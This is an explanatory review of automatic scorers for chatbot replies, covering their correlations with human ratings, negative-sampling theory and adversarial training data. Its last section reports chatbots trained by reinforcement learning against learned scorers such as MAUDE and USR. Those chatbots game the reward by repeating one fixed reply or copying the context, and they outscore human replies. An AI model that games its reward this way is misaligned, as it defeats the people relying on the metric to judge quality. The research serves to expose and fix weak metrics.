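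The results by type of chatbot offer some support for the original argument. BERT-RUBER's correlation was 0.14 higher than RUBER's for chatbots that generate their own text, and 0.30 higher for retrieval systems, which return sentences written by people. Retrieved replies are nearly always fluent, so their quality depends mostly on whether they fit the context. However, most of the retrieval systems were in the GRADE data, so this is largely the same evidence grouped differently.

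### What happened with the strongest chatbots?

Three of the ten datasets use conversations from DailyDialog. Comparing them removes some of the differences in subject and style. These are the Pearson correlations for scorers that need no reference:

| Scorer | PredictiveEngage data | HolisticEval data | GRADE data |
|---|---|---|---|
| USL-H | 0.688 | 0.486 | 0.108 |
| USR | 0.582 | 0.589 | 0.057 |
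| GRADE | 0.600 | 0.678 | 0.278 |
| DEB | 0.516 | 0.584 | 0.337 |
| MAUDE | 0.104 | 0.275 | −0.036 |

DEB is a version of BERT pretrained on Reddit conversations and then trained with human-written irrelevant replies. All five scorers use contextual encoders, and all five did worst on the GRADE data, with USL-H going from very good to nearly useless. Contextual representations therefore don't guarantee good results with better chatbots, even when the conversations come from a familiar source.

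The datasets still differ in other ways. The PredictiveEngage data mix human replies with those of an LSTM network, and the gap in quality between them is easy to see. Raters of the HolisticEval data judged only whether a reply was coherent with its context. The GRADE contexts contain two turns, while the others contain only one. RUBER and BERT-RUBER are missing from the table because the PredictiveEngage and HolisticEval data have no reference replies.

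They are missing from the FED and DSTC9 results for the same reason, so Yeh and colleagues never compared static and contextual versions of RUBER on the strongest chatbots of the time. The FED raters judged both single replies and whole conversations. The other automatic scorers had the following Pearson correlations.

| Scorer | FED, single replies | FED, conversations | DSTC9, conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
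| DynaEval | 0.319 | 0.503 | 0.093 |
| DEB | 0.230 | −0.130 | 0.085 |
| USL-H | 0.201 | 0.073 | 0.105 |
| GRADE | 0.134 | −0.034 | −0.078 |
| FED | 0.120 | 0.222 | 0.128 |
| USR | 0.114 | 0.093 | 0.019 |
| FlowScore | −0.065 | −0.073 | 0.147 |

DynaEval uses RoBERTa and represents a conversation as a graph of connected turns. FED uses DialoGPT to estimate how likely certain follow-up remarks are, and FlowScore models how the content develops from turn to turn. All three measure more than how well one reply fits its context, which probably helped them score whole conversations. But the best correlation on DSTC9 was still only 0.147.

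Yeh and colleagues suggest that long contexts may explain the poor results for single replies in FED, because many scorers were trained only on short ones. But length can't explain why USL-H fell from 0.50 on PersonaChat to 0.20 on FED, or why GRADE fell from 0.36 to 0.13, since PersonaChat's contexts are slightly longer than FED's, at 98 words against 87. Both scorers were trained on DailyDialog, so neither dataset was in their training data.

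A more likely explanation is that many scorers rely on signs of quality that stop being useful once every reply is fluent. *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation* (2022) reports that reference-free dialogue metrics correlated more strongly with length and perplexity than with human scores. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. Neither measure uses the context, so a good reply and a bad one can easily have the same length and perplexity. An odd length or wording may reveal a weak chatbot's mistakes, but it is less likely to show why one of Meena's replies was better than another.

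### How a narrow range of quality lowers a correlation

A correlation can also fall when the replies are all similar in quality, even if the scorer is just as accurate as before. Statisticians call this range restriction.

Suppose a scorer is always wrong by exactly one point, half the time too high and half the time too low. It scores eight replies, two for each human rating:

| Human rating | Score of one reply | Score of the other |
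|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 5 |
| 5 | 4 | 6 |

The ratings have a variance, or average squared distance from the mean, of 2.5. The errors are unrelated to the ratings and add 1, so the scores have a variance of 3.5. The correlation between ratings and scores is therefore √(2.5/3.5), or 0.85. Among the four replies rated 4 or 5, the ratings have a variance of only 0.25 and the scores have a variance of 1.25. The correlation falls to √(0.25/1.25), or 0.45, although the errors are the same size.

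In general, if the standard deviation of the ratings shrinks to a fraction u of its former size and the errors stay the same, a correlation r becomes

ur / √(1 − r² + u²r²)

This formula shows that range restriction can't explain BERT-RUBER's larger advantage on the GRADE data. If u were 0.5, RUBER's average of 0.16 would fall to 0.08 and BERT-RUBER's 0.27 to 0.14. The gap would shrink from 0.11 to 0.06, whereas the measured gap grew to 0.27. A narrower range also can't reduce a useful scorer's correlation to zero.

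The GRADE data may not have a narrower range. Huang and colleagues report that the ConvAI2 ratings were evenly distributed from 1 to 5, yet RUBER had no correlation with them. This is the best evidence in the study that static vectors were the problem, because a shortage of good or bad replies can't explain the result.

A narrower spread of ratings (range restriction) could explain part of the drop in correlation from the PredictiveEngage data to the GRADE data, but not all of it. The spread would have to shrink to 59% of its former size to lower DEB's correlation from 0.52 to 0.34, to 39% to explain the GRADE scorer's drop, and to 11% to explain USL-H's. All three scorers judged the same replies, so these percentages should match if range restriction is the only cause. Some scorers must also have become less accurate.

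A direct test would take one set of contexts, divide the replies by quality, and compare RUBER with BERT-RUBER in each group. Dividing them by human rating would restrict the range of ratings in each group, so researchers would have to correct for that or divide the replies by chatbot instead. Huang and colleagues came close by reporting correlations separately for each chatbot on ConvAI2. GRADE outperformed the other metrics on replies from DialoGPT and the BERT-based retrieval system, and they conclude that it is better at judging high-quality replies. But they didn't test a static version of RUBER, and GRADE also differs from BERT-RUBER in its training examples and its use of a topic graph, so their results don't isolate the effect of contextual vectors.

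### Ranking whole chatbots

Yeh and colleagues also calculated system-level correlations. On GRADE's DailyDialog and EmpatheticDialogues data, every one of these is 1.000 or −1.000, because each dataset has only two chatbots and a straight line always passes through two points. If the chatbots' average ratings are 3.0 and 3.1 and their average scores are 0.50 and 0.51, the correlation is 1. If the second chatbot's average score is 0.49 instead, the correlation is −1. A scorer that guessed at random would get a correlation of 1 half the time. The published table leaves the Spearman values unmarked, as if they were statistically significant.

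RUBER and BERT-RUBER both scored −1.000 on DailyDialog and 1.000 on EmpatheticDialogues. These figures show only that both gave the lower-rated chatbot the higher score on DailyDialog and the lower score on EmpatheticDialogues.

With four or five sources of replies, the results are still unreliable, and the better metric for ranking chatbots differs between datasets. RUBER, which uses static vectors, had a Spearman correlation of 1.000 on both USR datasets, while BERT-RUBER had 0.900 on Topical-Chat and 0.200 on PersonaChat. On ConvAI2, which also has four chatbots, BERT-RUBER did better, with 1.000 compared with −0.400 for RUBER.

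DSTC6 and DSTC9 have more chatbots. The paper gives 11 for DSTC6 and 20 for DSTC9, but the values it marks as significant are consistent with the reverse, 20 for DSTC6 and 11 for DSTC9. On DSTC6, BERT-RUBER's Pearson correlation was 0.825, but its Spearman correlation was only 0.093, so it ranked the chatbots barely better than chance. One or two chatbots with extreme ratings could cause such a difference. On DSTC9, FlowScore's Pearson correlation was 0.907, while GRADE's was −0.674, so GRADE tended to give higher scores to the chatbots that people liked less.

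In *How to Choose How to Choose Your Chatbot*, Khayrallah, Akhtar and colleagues (2023) used far more systems. They trained 1,750 small chatbots with different settings, added six larger public ones, and compared how various metrics ranked them. The metrics agreed much less about the top-scoring systems than about all systems. On a set of single-turn prompts, 48% of the systems were in the top tenth on at least one metric. Perfect agreement would have given 10%, and six unrelated metrics would give about 47%.

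This study has no human ratings, so it shows that the metrics disagreed but not which were wrong. Part of the lower agreement comes from how Khayrallah and colleagues chose the top systems, because they included any system in the top 1% on any metric. A system with a mediocre score on one metric could enter the group only by scoring high on another, so even two unrelated metrics would be negatively correlated within it. Khayrallah and colleagues also cite studies of translation and text simplification in which metrics agreed less with human raters among the better systems. Those studies address accuracy more directly, but they aren't about dialogue.

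### BERT-RUBER in conversational search

In *Meta-evaluation of Conversational Search Evaluation Metrics*, Liu, Zhou and Wilson (2021) tested the blended BERT-RUBER on another task, in which people look for information through conversation. They used MSDialog, which comes from a support forum for Microsoft products, and Wizard of Wikipedia, which contains conversations based on encyclopedia articles. They trained the unreferenced half separately on each dataset's conversations.

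Each test item was a pair of texts of which people had preferred one. On the forum, the preferred message was the one with more "helpful" votes, and it needed more than five. In Wizard of Wikipedia, it was the sentence that a person had selected as the basis for a reply. The figures show how often each metric gave the preferred text a higher score:

| Metric | MSDialog | Wizard of Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
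| Random choice | 50.0% | 50.2% |
| METEOR | 55.7% | 94.0% |
| BERTScore | 56.8% | 90.8% |
| BERT-RUBER | 73.0% | 68.6% |

BERT-RUBER was by far the best of ten metrics on MSDialog and the worst on Wizard of Wikipedia. Liu, Zhou and Wilson attribute this to its sensitivity to the training data, but the design of the Wizard of Wikipedia test is probably just as important. The reference reply was based on the selected sentence, so the two usually share many words, which favors metrics that compare a text with the reference. The researchers warn that this may exaggerate the performance of word-overlap metrics.

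The forum result is more relevant here because people wrote all the messages, and BERT-RUBER still often picked the one readers found more helpful. BERTScore also uses contextual vectors but did little better than METEOR, so BERT-RUBER's advantage probably came from learning how answers relate to questions, not from contextual vectors alone. The study didn't include a RUBER with static vectors trained on the same forum, which would have shown how much the contextual vectors contributed.

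BERT-RUBER was much less useful for comparing whole systems. Liu, Zhou and Wilson ran 23 systems on each dataset and counted how many of the 253 pairs each metric could separate with statistical significance. BERT-RUBER separated 36% of the pairs on MSDialog and 40% on Wizard of Wikipedia, compared with 66% and 57% for METEOR. When each system returned five answers at once, BERT-RUBER separated none of the pairs on Wizard of Wikipedia. A developer can learn little from a metric that finds almost no differences, though one that finds more may still rank the systems incorrectly.

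### New data and replies written only by people

*Automatic Evaluation and Moderation of Open-domain Dialogue Systems* (Zhang, Sedoc and colleagues, 2021) reports the results of a track of the tenth Dialog System Technology Challenge that tested automatic scorers. Nine teams developed scorers using 14 public datasets, including the USR, GRADE and FED data, but the rules forbade training directly on human ratings. The organisers then tested the scorers on five datasets that the teams had not seen. Two of these contained replies from eight chatbots that ranged from LSTM networks to GPT-3, and one contained only replies written by people.

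These are Spearman correlations for the organisers' baseline and the six teams with the best results on the development data:

| Scorer | Development data, average | Hidden data, average | Human replies only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| Team 1 | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Team 5 | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| Team 6 | 0.39 | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| Team 7 | 0.52 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Team 8 | 0.39 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
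| Team 9 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

All nine teams did worse on the hidden data. Zhang, Sedoc and colleagues say this was expected because the two collections differ, and they call the hidden datasets challenging. But their baseline improved from 0.14 to 0.18, so the hidden replies can't have been harder for every scorer. Much of the drop probably came from fitting the scorers too closely to the development data. Team 7, the extreme case, had the best average correlation on the development data and almost none on the hidden data.

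Teams 1, 5 and 8, which had the best averages on the hidden data, all combined several scorers. Yeh and colleagues had seen a similar benefit from averaging all their metrics. The average reached 0.46 on Topical-Chat, where the best single metric had 0.41, and 0.52 on PersonaChat, where the best had 0.50. But on GRADE's DailyDialog replies it reached only 0.16, while DEB alone had 0.34.

The dataset with only human replies comes closest to a test on uniformly good replies. Four annotators judged on a three-point scale whether each reply was a valid continuation of the conversation. The nine teams averaged 0.12, their lowest result on any of the hidden datasets. Range restriction probably accounts for some of this, since most human replies are acceptable and a three-point scale captures few of the finer differences between them.

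Teams 1 and 9 did much better than the others on these replies, at 0.28 and 0.26. Both used DailyDialog++, a collection in which people wrote suitable and deliberately misleading replies to the same contexts. Team 1 included DEB in its combination, and Team 9 used another scorer trained on the collection. Two teams are too few to show that these examples caused the improvement, but Yeh and colleagues' results are consistent with that explanation. DEB was the best of their metrics on GRADE's DailyDialog and EmpatheticDialogues replies, with correlations more than twice BERT-RUBER's, although both scorers are built on BERT. With good replies, the examples a scorer learns from may matter more than the switch to contextual vectors.

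## What does a scorer learn from randomly chosen bad replies?

Most of these scorers learned by negative sampling, which never shows them what makes a reply good. With cross-entropy loss, the score this training aims for can be derived exactly, and it measures how strongly a reply is tied to its context.

### The ideal score

Let p(r|c) be the probability that reply r follows context c in real conversations, and let p(r) be the probability of drawing r at random from all replies. Suppose the training data contain one random negative for every true reply. Among the examples with context c, r then turns up as the true reply in proportion to p(r|c) and as the negative in proportion to p(r). If the scorer gives this pair a score of s, its average contribution to the loss is proportional to

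−p(r|c) log s − p(r) log(1 − s)

This is lowest where its slope with respect to s is zero, which means that p(r|c)/s = p(r)/(1 − s). Solving for s gives

s = p(r|c) / (p(r|c) + p(r))

The odds, s/(1 − s), are therefore p(r|c)/p(r), and their logarithm is

log( s / (1 − s) ) = log( p(r|c) / p(r) )

The right-hand side is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of the context and the reply. It is positive if the reply is more likely in this context than overall, zero if the context makes no difference, and negative if the reply is less likely in this context.

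An ideal scorer gives 100/101, or about 0.99, to a specific reply that is 100 times more likely in this context than overall. It gives 0.5 to a generic reply that is equally likely in every context, no matter how well the reply fits.

The same reasoning applies outside dialogue. Mohamed and Lakshminarayanan (2016), in *Learning in Implicit Generative Models*, explain that a classifier trained with this loss to separate two sets of samples estimates the ratio of their probabilities. Levy and Goldberg, in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, derived the link to PMI for word2vec, which produced RUBER's static vectors and learns to tell real pairs of nearby words from random pairs. With k random negatives for each real pair, the ideal log-odds are PMI − log k. For a dialogue scorer, five negatives per true reply would lower the generic reply's ideal score from 0.5 to 0.17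 and the specific reply's from 0.99 to 0.95. The ranking would stay the same, but a fixed pass mark of 0.5 would become stricter.

Levy and Goldberg assume a model flexible enough to fit every pair separately. A dialogue scorer can't do this, because most longer replies occur only once in its training data, so it has to generalise from similar ones. Its scores can therefore be far from the ideal. In an example from *PONE*, someone says "Tell me a little bit about yourself please" and the chatbot answers "Ok, thank you very much." That answer is surely rarer after this request than overall, so its ideal score is below 0.5. BERT-RUBER gave it 0.99, while human raters gave it 0.20 on the same scale.

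### Related replies and good replies

PMI does not measure truth, helpfulness or interest. Suppose that 70% of people asked for the capital of Australia say "Canberra" and 30% say "Sydney", and that "Canberra" makes up one in 10,000 of all replies and "Sydney" one in 1,000. "Canberra" is then 7,000 times more likely after this question than overall, and "Sydney" 300 times more likely. Their ideal scores are 0.9999 and 0.997, so the wrong answer scores almost as high as the right one. An unhelpful answer that people often give to a particular question would score high for the same reason. A dull remark about a bus timetable could outscore a joke that would suit many conversations.

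A short reply can also be perfect and still score lower than a more specific reply that may be no better. For example, "Yes, of course" is a good answer when a customer asks to try something on, but its ideal score is only 0.91 if it is ten times as likely after such a request as it is overall.

Relatedness is therefore useful for spotting a weak chatbot's off-topic replies, but it says much less about which of two relevant replies is better.

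RUBER's ranking loss has no such exact interpretation. Gao and Zhou (2012) analysed losses of this form in *On the Consistency of AUC Pairwise Optimization*. With only two items, the loss is lowest when the one more likely to be a true example leads by exactly the margin, however much more likely it is, so the gap doesn't measure the strength of the association. Three items can't all satisfy this rule at once. With RUBER's margin of 0.05, if C leads B by 0.05 and B leads A by 0.05, then C leads A by 0.10, not 0.05. Gao and Zhou prove that minimising this loss doesn't guarantee the right order, even with unlimited data. The flaw may matter little in practice, since GRADE used a ranking loss and was one of the better scorers of its time.

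### Estimating mutual information directly

Guo, Huang and Kong (2026), in *PMIScore*, built a scorer whose output is meant to be the PMI itself. A language model with at most 8 billion parameters reads the context and reply inside a prompt about relevance and turns them into one vector. The language model stays frozen, and a small network learns to convert the vector into a score s by minimising

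−(average of s over true pairs) + (average of e^s over mismatched pairs)

For a single context-reply pair, the loss is proportional to −p(r|c)s + p(r)e^s. It is lowest when e^s = p(r|c)/p(r), so the ideal score s is the log of that ratio, which is the pointwise mutual information (PMI). Averaging the loss separately over real and random replies keeps the number of random replies from shifting this ideal score.

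The log-odds of an ordinary cross-entropy classifier have the same ideal value, as derived above, although Guo and colleagues write that a score corresponding to PMI requires an objective of this kind. They didn't include an ordinary cross-entropy classifier in their comparison, so their results can't show whether the new loss improves on the old one.

They first tested the method on artificial conversations with known PMI. They set the probability of each pairing of 20 contexts with 20 replies, sampled 5,000 pairs, and had a language model paraphrase them. When the pairs fell into topic groups, the largest model's scores had a correlation of 0.81 with the true PMI. MINE, an earlier neural estimator of mutual information, matched that correlation but had a slightly larger mean squared error (0.40 against 0.34). When each context had mainly one matching reply, the correlations were 0.66 and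 0.64, but MINE's error was over four times as large.

For real conversations, Guo and colleagues trained on 3,000 context-reply pairs in English and another 3,000 in Chinese. They compared the scores with human ratings of relevance for 375 English and 1,589 Chinese replies. Averaged over six language models, the Spearman correlations were:

| Method | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| PMIScore | 0.41 | 0.50 |
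| MINE | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| InfoNCE, which learns to pick the true reply from several | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| Kernel density estimation, a classical statistical method | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Asking the language model for a score | 0.13 | 0.11 |

PMIScore had the best average in both languages, but its lead over MINE was small, and kernel density estimation beat it on English with two of the six models. Direct prompting did poorly, but the models were small, so this is weak evidence about larger ones.

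The paper presents PMIScore as a measure of engagement, but the human raters judged relevance. Their ratings support the view that PMI captures relatedness, but don't show whether it captures engagement. Guo and colleagues also argue that replies that copy the context have low PMI because they add no information. They don't test this, and their definition of PMI suggests the opposite. "Your presentation was a disaster?" is much more likely after "My presentation was a disaster" than after most other remarks, so its PMI should be high.

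### Good replies among the negatives

Some randomly drawn replies happen to suit the context. In *Improving Dialog Evaluation with a Multi-reference Adversarial Dataset and Large Scale Pretraining*, Sai, Mohankumar and colleagues (2020) asked people to check 500 randomly drawn replies that had been labelled bad. They judged 95% of them irrelevant, so about one in 20 was a reasonable reply with the wrong label. The share would probably have been higher if the researchers had not avoided short replies that might fit anywhere.

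A randomly drawn reply will sometimes fit the context. This is as it should be when the scorer is meant to estimate pointwise mutual information (PMI), and it is why the ideal score of a generic reply is 0.5. But if a researcher wants the score to mean "good reply", labeling these replies as bad is an error, because it trains the scorer to give some good replies lower scores.

Mislabelled negatives also limit a scorer's maximum test accuracy. If half the test replies are random negatives and 5% of those are fine, a perfect judge of relevance would agree with 97.5% of the labels. That leaves plenty of room for improvement, so a more serious problem is that most of the other 95% of random negatives are too easy. A scorer can reject them because they have no words related to the context.

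### DailyDialog++ and DEB

To measure how much scorers depend on such clues, Sai and colleagues created DailyDialog++. It has 19,071 contexts from DailyDialog, each with five relevant replies written by annotators. For 11,429 of the contexts, annotators also wrote five adversarial replies, which use words from the context or related words but don't answer it. Two other annotators checked each adversarial reply and removed or changed any that were acceptable or borderline.

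In one context, a speaker boasts that 30 push-ups a minute is "a piece of cake" and the other speaker doubts it. "Start your timer, here we go" is a relevant reply. The adversarial replies include "Would you like to eat a piece of cake before gym?"

The same researchers built DEB ("Dialog Evaluation using BERT"), which reads the context and reply together. They took 727 million context-reply pairs from Reddit, held back a tenth for testing, and trained DEB on the rest with an equal number of random negatives. During this stage it also predicted hidden words, as BERT does. They then fine-tuned it on DailyDialog++ with random negatives only.

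DEB correctly classified 88.27% of replies in a test with relevant replies and random negatives. When adversarial replies replaced the random ones, its accuracy fell to 66.75%. It still accepted about 88% of the relevant replies, but it rejected only 45.6% of the adversarial ones, less than the 50% expected from random guessing.

Other scorers had the same weakness. BERT-RUBER here is the unreferenced half alone, and RUBER-Large is a bigger version of RUBER's unreferenced half. These are accuracies in percent:

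| Scorer | Trained on random negatives: random test | Adversarial test | Trained on both kinds: random test | Adversarial test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-RUBER | 74.67 | 60.14 | 73.87 | 86.61 |
| RUBER | 78.18 | 64.96 | 75.11 | 83.88 |
| RUBER-Large | 82.35 | 68.94 | 79.91 | 86.54 |
| DEB | 88.27 | 66.75 | 88.67 | 92.65 |

Training on more random negatives barely improved accuracy on adversarial replies. Before any training on dialogue, BERT's next-sentence prediction was 72.65% accurate on the random test and 58.10% accurate on the adversarial one. Training on Reddit raised the first figure to 84.16% but the second only to 59.82%. By contrast, adding adversarial replies for about 100 contexts to the fine-tuning data raised the share of adversarial replies that DEB rejected from 45.6% to 70.85%.

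The 500 extra examples may have taught DEB to recognise how the annotators wrote bad replies, and it's unlikely that they taught it to understand conversations much better. The adversarial replies average 13.8 words and the relevant ones 10.1, so length alone gives a clue. After training on both kinds of negative, DEB did better on the adversarial test than on the random one, which also suggests that the adversarial replies had become easy to spot.

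Training on adversarial negatives alone had a cost. RUBER-Large then reached 90.49% on the adversarial test but only 63.99% on the random one. The formula for the ideal score helps explain this. If researchers draw negatives for context c from some other distribution q(r|c), the ideal score becomes

s = p(r|c) / (p(r|c) + q(r|c))

When every negative shares words with the context, unrelated replies are rare among both the true replies and the negatives, so training provides almost no evidence about how to score them. A network could even learn to treat shared words as a sign of a bad reply.

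Sai and colleagues also tested the scorers on 500 replies from five chatbots, including two sizes of DialoGPT. Five people rated each reply. DEB's Pearson correlation with the ratings was 0.44, compared with 0.36 for a version trained without the Reddit stage. So the extra random negatives helped with real chatbots, though they barely helped with adversarial replies.

In this test, RUBER had a correlation of 0.11, RUBER-Large 0.27 and BERT-RUBER only 0.02. Yeh and colleagues found the opposite order for RUBER and BERT-RUBER. A likely reason is that training on conversations helped more in this comparison than contextual vectors did. Both versions of RUBER had first been trained on 20 million Reddit contexts, while BERT-RUBER had a frozen encoder and was trained on no dialogue outside DailyDialog++.

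### Choosing harder negatives

*PONE* describes a way to find harder negatives without asking anyone to write them. Like GRADE, it draws candidate replies at random and compares their BERT vectors with the true reply's. If cos_i is the cosine similarity between candidate i and the true reply, it picks that candidate as the negative with probability

exp(cos_i / t) / Σ_j exp(cos_j / t)

The temperature t controls how strongly the method favours similar replies, and values between 0.05 and 0.1 worked best. At a temperature of 0.1, a candidate with a similarity of 0.9 is about 7 times as likely to be picked as one with 0.7, and at 0.05 it is about 55 times as likely.

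For the true reply "I'm an engineer at IBM", one random negative was "Wow. You are really a heavy smoker." The weighted method picked "I used to work as a teacher." This is much harder to reject, but it would also be a reasonable answer to a question about someone's career. The more a negative resembles the true reply, the more likely it is to be a good reply too.

PONE also adds positive examples. A separate chatbot generates five replies to each context, and the scorer repeatedly relabels them and retrains until the labels stop changing. The relabeling is meant to remove generated replies that don't fit the context.

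The researchers compared versions of PONE with BERT-RUBER on four sets of 100 chatbot replies, two in English and two in Chinese. Three volunteers rated each reply. The average Pearson correlations were:

| Scorer | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| BERT-RUBER | 0.37 |
| With weighted negatives only | 0.42 |
| With generated positives only | 0.48 |
| Full PONE | 0.50 |

*PONE* reports an average improvement of 13.18% over BERT-RUBER, meaning that the correlation coefficient, averaged over Pearson and Spearman, rose by 0.13. The relative improvement was over a third. Weighted negatives helped on all four sets, but generated positives helped about twice as much. Some of the benefit from generated positives may come from familiarity, because the chatbot that generated them was the same type of network as one of the chatbots tested. The individual gains are also uncertain because each set had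 only 100 replies. On the shared test sets, PONE's lead over BERT-RUBER was usually much smaller.

### Generating hard negatives

A search for similar replies can only find replies already in the data. Gupta, Tsvetkov and Bigham (2021) generated new bad replies instead, in *Synthesizing Adversarial Negative Responses for Robust Response Ranking and Evaluation*. They began by listing mistakes that a scorer can miss if it relies on the content a reply shares with the conversation. A reply can refer to the wrong time, for instance by describing yesterday in answer to a question about next Monday. It can also suit the wrong speaker. When a job interviewer asks what salary the applicant expects, "If you work overtime, I will pay you extra salary" is on topic, but it is something the employer would say.

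The mask-and-fill method starts with the true reply, a turn from the context or a similar reply from elsewhere. It blanks out at least two stretches of text, and a version of the language model GPT-2 fills them in based on an unrelated context. After a question about a hotel stay, the result might be a sentence about enjoying a marriage. To avoid producing another good reply by accident, the method prevents GPT-2 from reusing the removed words and makes closely related words 100 times less likely. It also discards results in which too few meaningful words changed.

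In the other method, the researchers train GPT-2 to write a reply from a context and a few keywords. They then give it keywords from the real context and have it answer an unrelated one. For "How long did it take you to get your license?", GPT-2 wrote "We will bring our license and documents." The best version, Key-sem, sometimes replaces a keyword with a related word, so that the reply can share the topic without repeating the word.

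Gupta and colleagues trained BERT scorers on DailyDialog++ with five random negatives and five negatives of the type they wanted to test for each context. They measured accuracy on relevant replies mixed with either adversarial or random ones. They also compared the scores with human ratings of 1,500 replies, most of them from chatbots.

| Extra negatives | Adversarial test, % | Random test, % | Correlation with human ratings, Pearson |
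|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 77.82 | 89.34 | 0.296 |
| Chosen for similarity to the true reply | 79.05 | 89.32 | 0.299 |
| True replies edited by fixed rules | 77.23 | 88.60 | 0.324 |
| Retrieved for words shared with the context | 84.42 | 87.68 | 0.310 |
| Mask-and-fill | 87.45 | 88.32 | 0.338 |
| Key-sem | 87.02 | 89.31 | 0.382 |
| Written by people | 91.22 | 88.04 | 0.348 |

Even with only random negatives, this scorer did better on the adversarial test than DEB's 66.75%. This may be partly because it had ten negatives for every five relevant replies, which lowers the ideal scores and makes a pass mark of 0.5 stricter. Its input also identified who spoke each turn.

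Training on Key-sem negatives instead of random ones raised the scorer's accuracy on the adversarial test by 9 percentage points and barely lowered it on the random test. The scorer's correlation with human ratings rose from 0.296 to 0.382, a larger gain than human-written negatives produced. Gupta and colleagues suggest that people find it hard to imitate chatbots' mistakes. Choosing negatives for their similarity to the true reply, an idea close to PONE's, raised the correlation by only 0.003.

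A scorer's accuracy on adversarial replies poorly predicted its agreement with human raters. Training on replies edited by fixed rules, such as swapping pronouns or adding a negation, slightly lowered accuracy on the adversarial test but raised the correlation with human ratings to 0.324. Training on human-written negatives gave by far the best accuracy but only the second-best correlation. Negatives that resemble chatbot mistakes are therefore a better choice for training a chatbot scorer, even if other negatives are harder to detect.

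Gupta and colleagues found that all their scorers, whatever their training method, tended to give indirect answers low scores. When someone asks "Will you join us for the concert?", "It is supposed to rain this week" can be a polite way of declining, but recognising this requires knowing why rain might keep someone at home. Hard negatives may make the problem worse, since many of them also don't directly address the context.

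## Can a chatbot earn high scores with bad replies?

A scorer that rejects good indirect answers can also make the opposite mistake and give a bad reply a high score. Researchers soon found such replies for ADEM, the 2017 scorer trained on human ratings. Sai, Das Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Re-evaluating ADEM*, took Twitter conversations whose replies people had rated 4 or higher out of 5 on average. They altered or replaced the replies and had ADEM score each version:

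| Reply | Average ADEM score | Scored above the original |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.75 | – |
| Punctuation removed | 2.85 | 64% |
| Word order reversed | 2.75 | 49% |
| Context repeated as the reply | 3.03 | – |
| "fantastic! how are you?" every time | 3.18 | 87% |

Removing punctuation hardly harms a reply, and people still gave a sample of unpunctuated replies an average score of 4.83. However, removing punctuation changed ADEM's scores and usually raised them.

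The scores also varied little, with a standard deviation of 0.34 for the original replies. The problem is that bad replies scored in the same range or above it. A narrow range alone isn't a fault, because correlation ignores the scale of the scores and the original replies were all good.

ADEM's formula makes high-scoring replies easy to search for. With the context and reference reply fixed, it reduces to

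score = **a**ᵀ**r** − b

where **r** is the reply's vector, and **a** and b don't depend on the reply. The score therefore rises steadily as **r** moves in the direction of **a**. Sai and colleagues used the gradient of the score to find vectors that scored 4.6 to 4.9, then looked for real replies with similar vectors among 470,000 tweets. The best ones they found averaged 3.62, and checking every tweet raised the average to 3.93. People rated 250 of the top-scoring replies at only 1.9 on average. For someone getting over a cold, ADEM gave 3.9 to an offer of "an autographed one" and 2.9 to a reply hoping the cold would clear up soon.

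### Training a chatbot against a scorer

Researchers used reinforcement learning to test whether newer scorers had weaknesses like ADEM's. In reinforcement learning, a chatbot writes replies, receives a reward for each one, and becomes more likely to write replies like those that received the highest rewards. If the reward is a scorer's output, training will tend to produce the kinds of replies that the scorer overrates.

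Deriu and Cieliebak (2019), in *Towards a Metric for Automated Conversational Dialogue System Evaluation and Improvement*, accidentally trained a chatbot to earn high scores with bad replies. They had trained an unreferenced scorer, AutoJudge, on 5,000 human-rated replies, and its Pearson correlation with human ratings was 0.57. When they used AutoJudge as the chatbot's reward, the total reward per conversation rose from 21.7 to 37.4, but many of the conversations became incoherent or useless. They think AutoJudge overrated empty and repetitive replies because its training data contained none. Adding artificial bad examples to that data lowered the correlation to 0.50 and didn't help the chatbot.

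Deriu, Tuggener and colleagues (2022), in *Probing the Robustness of Trained Metrics for Conversational Dialogue Systems*, turned this failure into a test. They started with Blenderbot, an open-domain chatbot from Facebook, and repeated four steps:

1. Take a context c from the data.
2. Have the chatbot write a reply r.
3. Score the reply with the scorer under test.
4. Change the chatbot's weights in proportion to A(c, r) × ∇ log π(r|c).

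Here π(r|c) is the probability the chatbot gives to the reply, and ∇ log π(r|c) is the direction in which changing the weights raises that probability fastest. The advantage, A(c, r), is how much higher the reply scored than a second network predicted. Training makes a reply with a positive advantage more likely, whether or not the reply makes sense.

The researchers tested six scorers on DailyDialog, EmpatheticDialogues and PersonaChat. Three were USR and two of its parts, one that learned to tell true replies from random ones (the "retrieval" part) and one that predicts hidden words. The others were MAUDE, a score from Blenderbot's own language model, and ATT, which its developers had trained to withstand attacks. For each of the 18 combinations of scorer and dataset, the researchers did ten training runs and examined the one with the highest reward.

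In 13 combinations, the chatbot settled on one reply for every context. With MAUDE on DailyDialog, the reply was "I hope it works out for you. What kind of car did you get?" MAUDE scored it 0.99 in one example where the other speaker had just mentioned a business meeting. In three combinations, the chatbot copied the context with slight changes, and in two it filled a template with words from the context. One template began "i'm not sure if i'd like to".

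The researchers also tested plain copying without any training. These are average scores, with USR's combined score on a different scale:

| Scorer | Dataset | Human replies | Learned strategy | Plain copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USR, retrieval part | DailyDialog | 0.928 | 0.998 (copying) | 0.998 |
| USR, retrieval part | EmpatheticDialogues | 0.891 | 0.994 (copying) | 0.996 |
| USR, retrieval part | PersonaChat | 0.927 | 0.977 (fixed) | 0.925 |
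| USR, combined | DailyDialog | 7.904 | 7.091 (template) | 9.429 |
| USR, combined | EmpatheticDialogues | 7.611 | 7.240 (template) | 9.617 |
| USR, combined | PersonaChat | 7.512 | 7.542 (copying) | 8.933 |
| MAUDE | DailyDialog | 0.898 | 0.985 (fixed) | 0.921 |
| MAUDE | EmpatheticDialogues | 0.942 | 0.976 (fixed) | 0.935 |
| MAUDE | PersonaChat | 0.951 | 0.933 (fixed) | 0.898 |

The learned strategy scored higher than human replies in 15 of the 18 combinations. Two of the three exceptions were USR's combined score on DailyDialog and EmpatheticDialogues. Plain copying scored higher than human replies on both, so training had failed to find the better strategy.

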